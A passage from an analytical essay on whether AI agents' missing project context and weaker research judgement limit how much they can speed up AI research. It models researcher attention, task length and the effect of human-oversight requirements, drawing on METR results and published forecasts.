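METR tested models' judgement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November 2026 that added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's original set. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

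Newsroom America also reports that METR now rates newer models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". An evaluation good enough to pass could presumably still be useless to professional evaluation designers.

The evaluation task tests project context as well as judgement, because whether METR finds a new evaluation useful depends partly on which ones it already has, what has gone wrong with them and what it wants to measure next. Even a gifted newcomer might propose something that METR had tried and abandoned. The philosophy task isolates judgement better because scoring an argument requires almost no project context. The models' shortfall there is therefore more likely to reflect weaker judgement.

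In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human expert. The problems in that study gave quick, numerical feedback, which designing a useful evaluation does not. The same model can therefore show excellent research judgement on tasks that developers can easily train for, but mediocre judgement on tasks that are harder to train for. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends on these harder-to-train tasks will stay difficult to establish.

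How much perfect memory would help the researcher in the example depends on whether the work that needs project context also needs judgement. Suppose that 5 of her own 8 hours depend only on project context and 3 only on judgement. Perfect memory would let agents take over the 5 hours and raise the ceiling from 5 to 13, while perfect judgement without memory would let them take over the 3 hours and raise it only to 8. But if every one of the 8 hours requires both, improving either alone changes nothing. Choosing the next direction requires both, because she has to remember what failed in week two and judge which of the remaining options to pursue.

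Better memory alone would therefore not remove a limit of judgement, though the two problems might share a remedy. People develop research taste by seeing how their choices turn out over many projects, and an agent that retained what it learned from its own work might do the same. Ordinary training has also improved judgement, from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in only a year. This evidence suggests that existing methods slowly improve the kind of judgement that people now supply.

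### Longer tasks and the attention they need

The third premise is that supplying context takes a minimum amount of attention. Even if that is true of each task, she can reduce the total by delegating fewer, larger tasks. If an agent could do the four 8-hour tasks as one 32-hour task, and this took 2 hours of her attention instead of 4, the week's work would take her 10 hours instead of 12, and the speedup would rise from 3.3 to 4.

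She saves attention because she explains the background once, answers each question once and reads one report. The agent also carries what it learns from the first part of the work into the next, so she doesn't have to pass it on.

Two hours is what she would need if attention grew with the square root of the task's length, so that a task four times as long took twice the attention. If that pattern continued, the speedup would keep rising:

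| Length of each delegated task | Attention per task | Attention per 32 delegated hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 3.3 |
| 32 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4.0 |
| 128 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour | 4.4 |
| 512 hours | 8 hours | 30 minutes | 4.7 |

The square-root pattern is invented. If attention grew in proportion to task length, as Liang's model assumes, she would gain nothing from longer tasks. Under the square-root pattern, the total attention needed can get arbitrarily close to zero as tasks get longer, even though every task still needs a person. The speedup stays below 5 only because of the 8 hours she keeps for herself.

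Longer tasks also have to succeed often enough to save her time. If each attempt at the 32-hour task took 2 hours of her time and half of the attempts failed, she would spend 4 hours on average, the same as on four short tasks that always succeeded. She would also see fewer intermediate results, and so lose even more understanding than she already does by delegating.

Automating tasks of this length is now plausible. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

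ezyang expects this trend to break. In January 2026, he forecast a "phase transition" when the context that a model needs for a good result exceeds what the surrounding tools can supply as it works. He gives the example of an agent asked to write a simple calculator program. If it also built an automated test suite and a system for reporting crashes, its user would be baffled. If the user planned to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The instruction is the same in both cases, and the agent has to know what the program is for.

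A simple calculation shows how a break could happen. Suppose that every 8 hours of work has a 10% chance of depending on a fact that the agent can't find, and that one missing fact makes the whole task fail. An 8-hour task then has a 90% chance of avoiding this problem, a 32-hour task 66%, a 128-hour task 19% and a 512-hour task only 0.1%. The same agent would seem fine for tasks of up to a few days and nearly useless for tasks of several months.

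If better tools cut the 10% to 1%, the chances of success on the two longest tasks would rise to 85% and 53%. Success would still drop off, but at tasks roughly ten times as long. Missing facts would do less damage if the agent could recognise them and ask, because each one would then take a few minutes of the researcher's time instead of spoiling the task.

Newsroom America reports that some capabilities in METR's update are still improving exponentially. This is weak evidence against ezyang's prediction of a break, because METR's tasks have mostly required little context, and a shortage of context should appear first in real projects.

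In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares estimates of METR's time horizon with the horizon on real work at OpenAI and Google. People have extrapolated the estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the real-work figures come from data the two companies published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. Between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

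By that ratio, an agent whose benchmark scores implied a horizon of 33 hours would complete real tasks of only about one hour at the same success rate. If the researcher had to divide her 32 hours of delegable work into one-hour tasks and spent 15 minutes on each, she would spend 8 hours in total and her speedup would be 2.5.

If context were running short, one would expect the gap to widen as tasks get longer. But work inside a company is also messier, and success is often harder to verify. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, but according to Newsroom America, people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Slower growth in the internal horizon also does not yet amount to a break. To test ezyang's forecast, OpenAI could give agents the same internal tasks with and without a thorough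 briefing from someone who knows the project. If the briefing removed most of the gap, missing context would be the main cause.

ezyang adds a doubt that has nothing to do with ability. People don't expect a coding agent to ask about partner teams and priorities, and they might find it irritating. Agents could therefore remain short-horizon in practice for some time after they had become able to build up context, because their users kept giving them small, closed tasks.

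### Whether faster research would remove the barrier

People and agents who work this way are doing AI research, which can include work on agents' lack of lasting project knowledge. If agents make research faster, they should also bring the remedy sooner. This weighs against the fourth premise, that nothing people and agents achieve while working this way will change the situation.

Suppose the remedy would take six years at the pace of research without AI. Greenblatt's conversion raises labour to the power 0.55, so a researcher uplift of 3.3 would make the research go about 1.9 times as fast. The remedy would then take about 3.1 years.

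Partial success would shorten the wait a little more. Suppose that halfway through the research, better memory lets agents take over 4 of the researcher's own 8 hours. If each delegated hour still takes as much of her attention as before, her uplift rises to 4.7 and the pace of research to 2.3 times the old one. The whole wait is then about 2.8 years instead of 3.1. The gain is small because computing power increasingly limits research as labour speeds up.

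Some people make a related argument that AI companies will build automated AI researchers first and then have millions of copies work out how to learn from experience. Patel calls this "super implausible" because he doubts that researchers that lack a basic ability children have could solve a problem people have struggled with for the better part of a century. His objection is a good one against automated researchers that work alone. It is much weaker when people carry the context, because the people can supply the ideas and remember which ones failed, while the agents only have to write code and run experiments.

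Other objections affect how long the wait would be:

| Assumption | Wait for the remedy |
|---|---|
| No help from AI | 6 years |
| Uplift of 3.3, labour exponent of 0.55 | 3.1 years |
| The same uplift, but a labour exponent of 0.3 | 4.2 years |
| Uplift of 3.3, exponent of 0.55, and two years of trials that nobody can shorten | 4.1 years |

A labour exponent of 0.3 means progress depends mostly on computing power for experiments. This could well be true of memory research if ideas that work in small models fail in large ones and researchers have to test them at full scale.

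Slow trials are a more specific problem. Researchers may need a three-month project to find out whether an agent still uses in month three what it learned in month one. They could replay the records of an old project at high speed to test whether the agent remembers facts, but a recorded project cannot respond to the agent's choices.

The remedy may also depend on one rare idea. If that idea were equally likely to come in any year, with an average wait of six years, the chance of still waiting would be 37% after six years and 19% after ten. If research went 1.9 times as fast and ideas came correspondingly sooner, these chances would fall to about 14% and 4%. Even if agents speed up only code and experiments and the idea has to come from a person, a researcher whose agents do most of the other work can think for nearly 27 hours a week instead of 8. The extra time should help unless ideas need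 time to mature.

Patel forecasts that the barrier will be temporary. He expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, and thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years of progress. He compares this to learning from examples in the prompt, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which developers are still improving. Dividing his range by 1.9 to account for AI's help would give about 2.6 to 5.2 years, but this would count that help twice if his forecast already includes it.

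Others expect a much faster change. Cotra writes that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. If they are right, the context barrier will disappear very soon or matter little.

However, a fixed human share is easy to miss in a trend while speedups are small. In the running example, her 8 hours would be 40% of her working time at an uplift of 2 and 80% at an uplift of 4. Extrapolating from when the share was 40% would greatly overestimate later uplift. If uplift at Anthropic is already between 3 and 5, people there would probably have noticed a share as large as hers, so theirs is either smaller or already shrinking. METR's published evidence cannot settle this, and METR says that both its own researchers and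 Anthropic's are significantly uncertain about how to interpret what they saw.

None of these objections implies that the ceiling is permanent. Even with no speedup, the six years of research needed to end it would be done in six years. The fourth premise holds only if no amount of research would ever give agents lasting project knowledge, or if people choose not to do the research or not to use its results.

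### Keeping people in the loop by choice

A company might keep researchers in charge of a project even after agents learn to carry its context. OpenAI writes that its people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. It says that whether and how to go further must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices. Governments could also require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research.

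Such a rule would cap the speedup in the same way as a context barrier. Suppose agents could do all 40 hours of the researcher's weekly work, but her company required her to spend 2 hours reviewing the project's direction and approving the next experiments. The maximum speedup would be 20x, the same as if agents lacked the context for 2 hours of her work.

Oversight also requires context. A researcher who had followed a project only through two-page summaries could sign an approval in a minute, but she would have little chance of noticing that the agents had built on a faulty run. For her approval to be worth having, she would also need to spend time staying informed. A company could reduce that time by having agents prepare better explanations, and it would be under pressure to do so if a competitor needed less time.

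A ceiling of this kind would last as long as companies and governments thought human control was worth the slower pace. Technical advances such as better memory for agents would not remove it.
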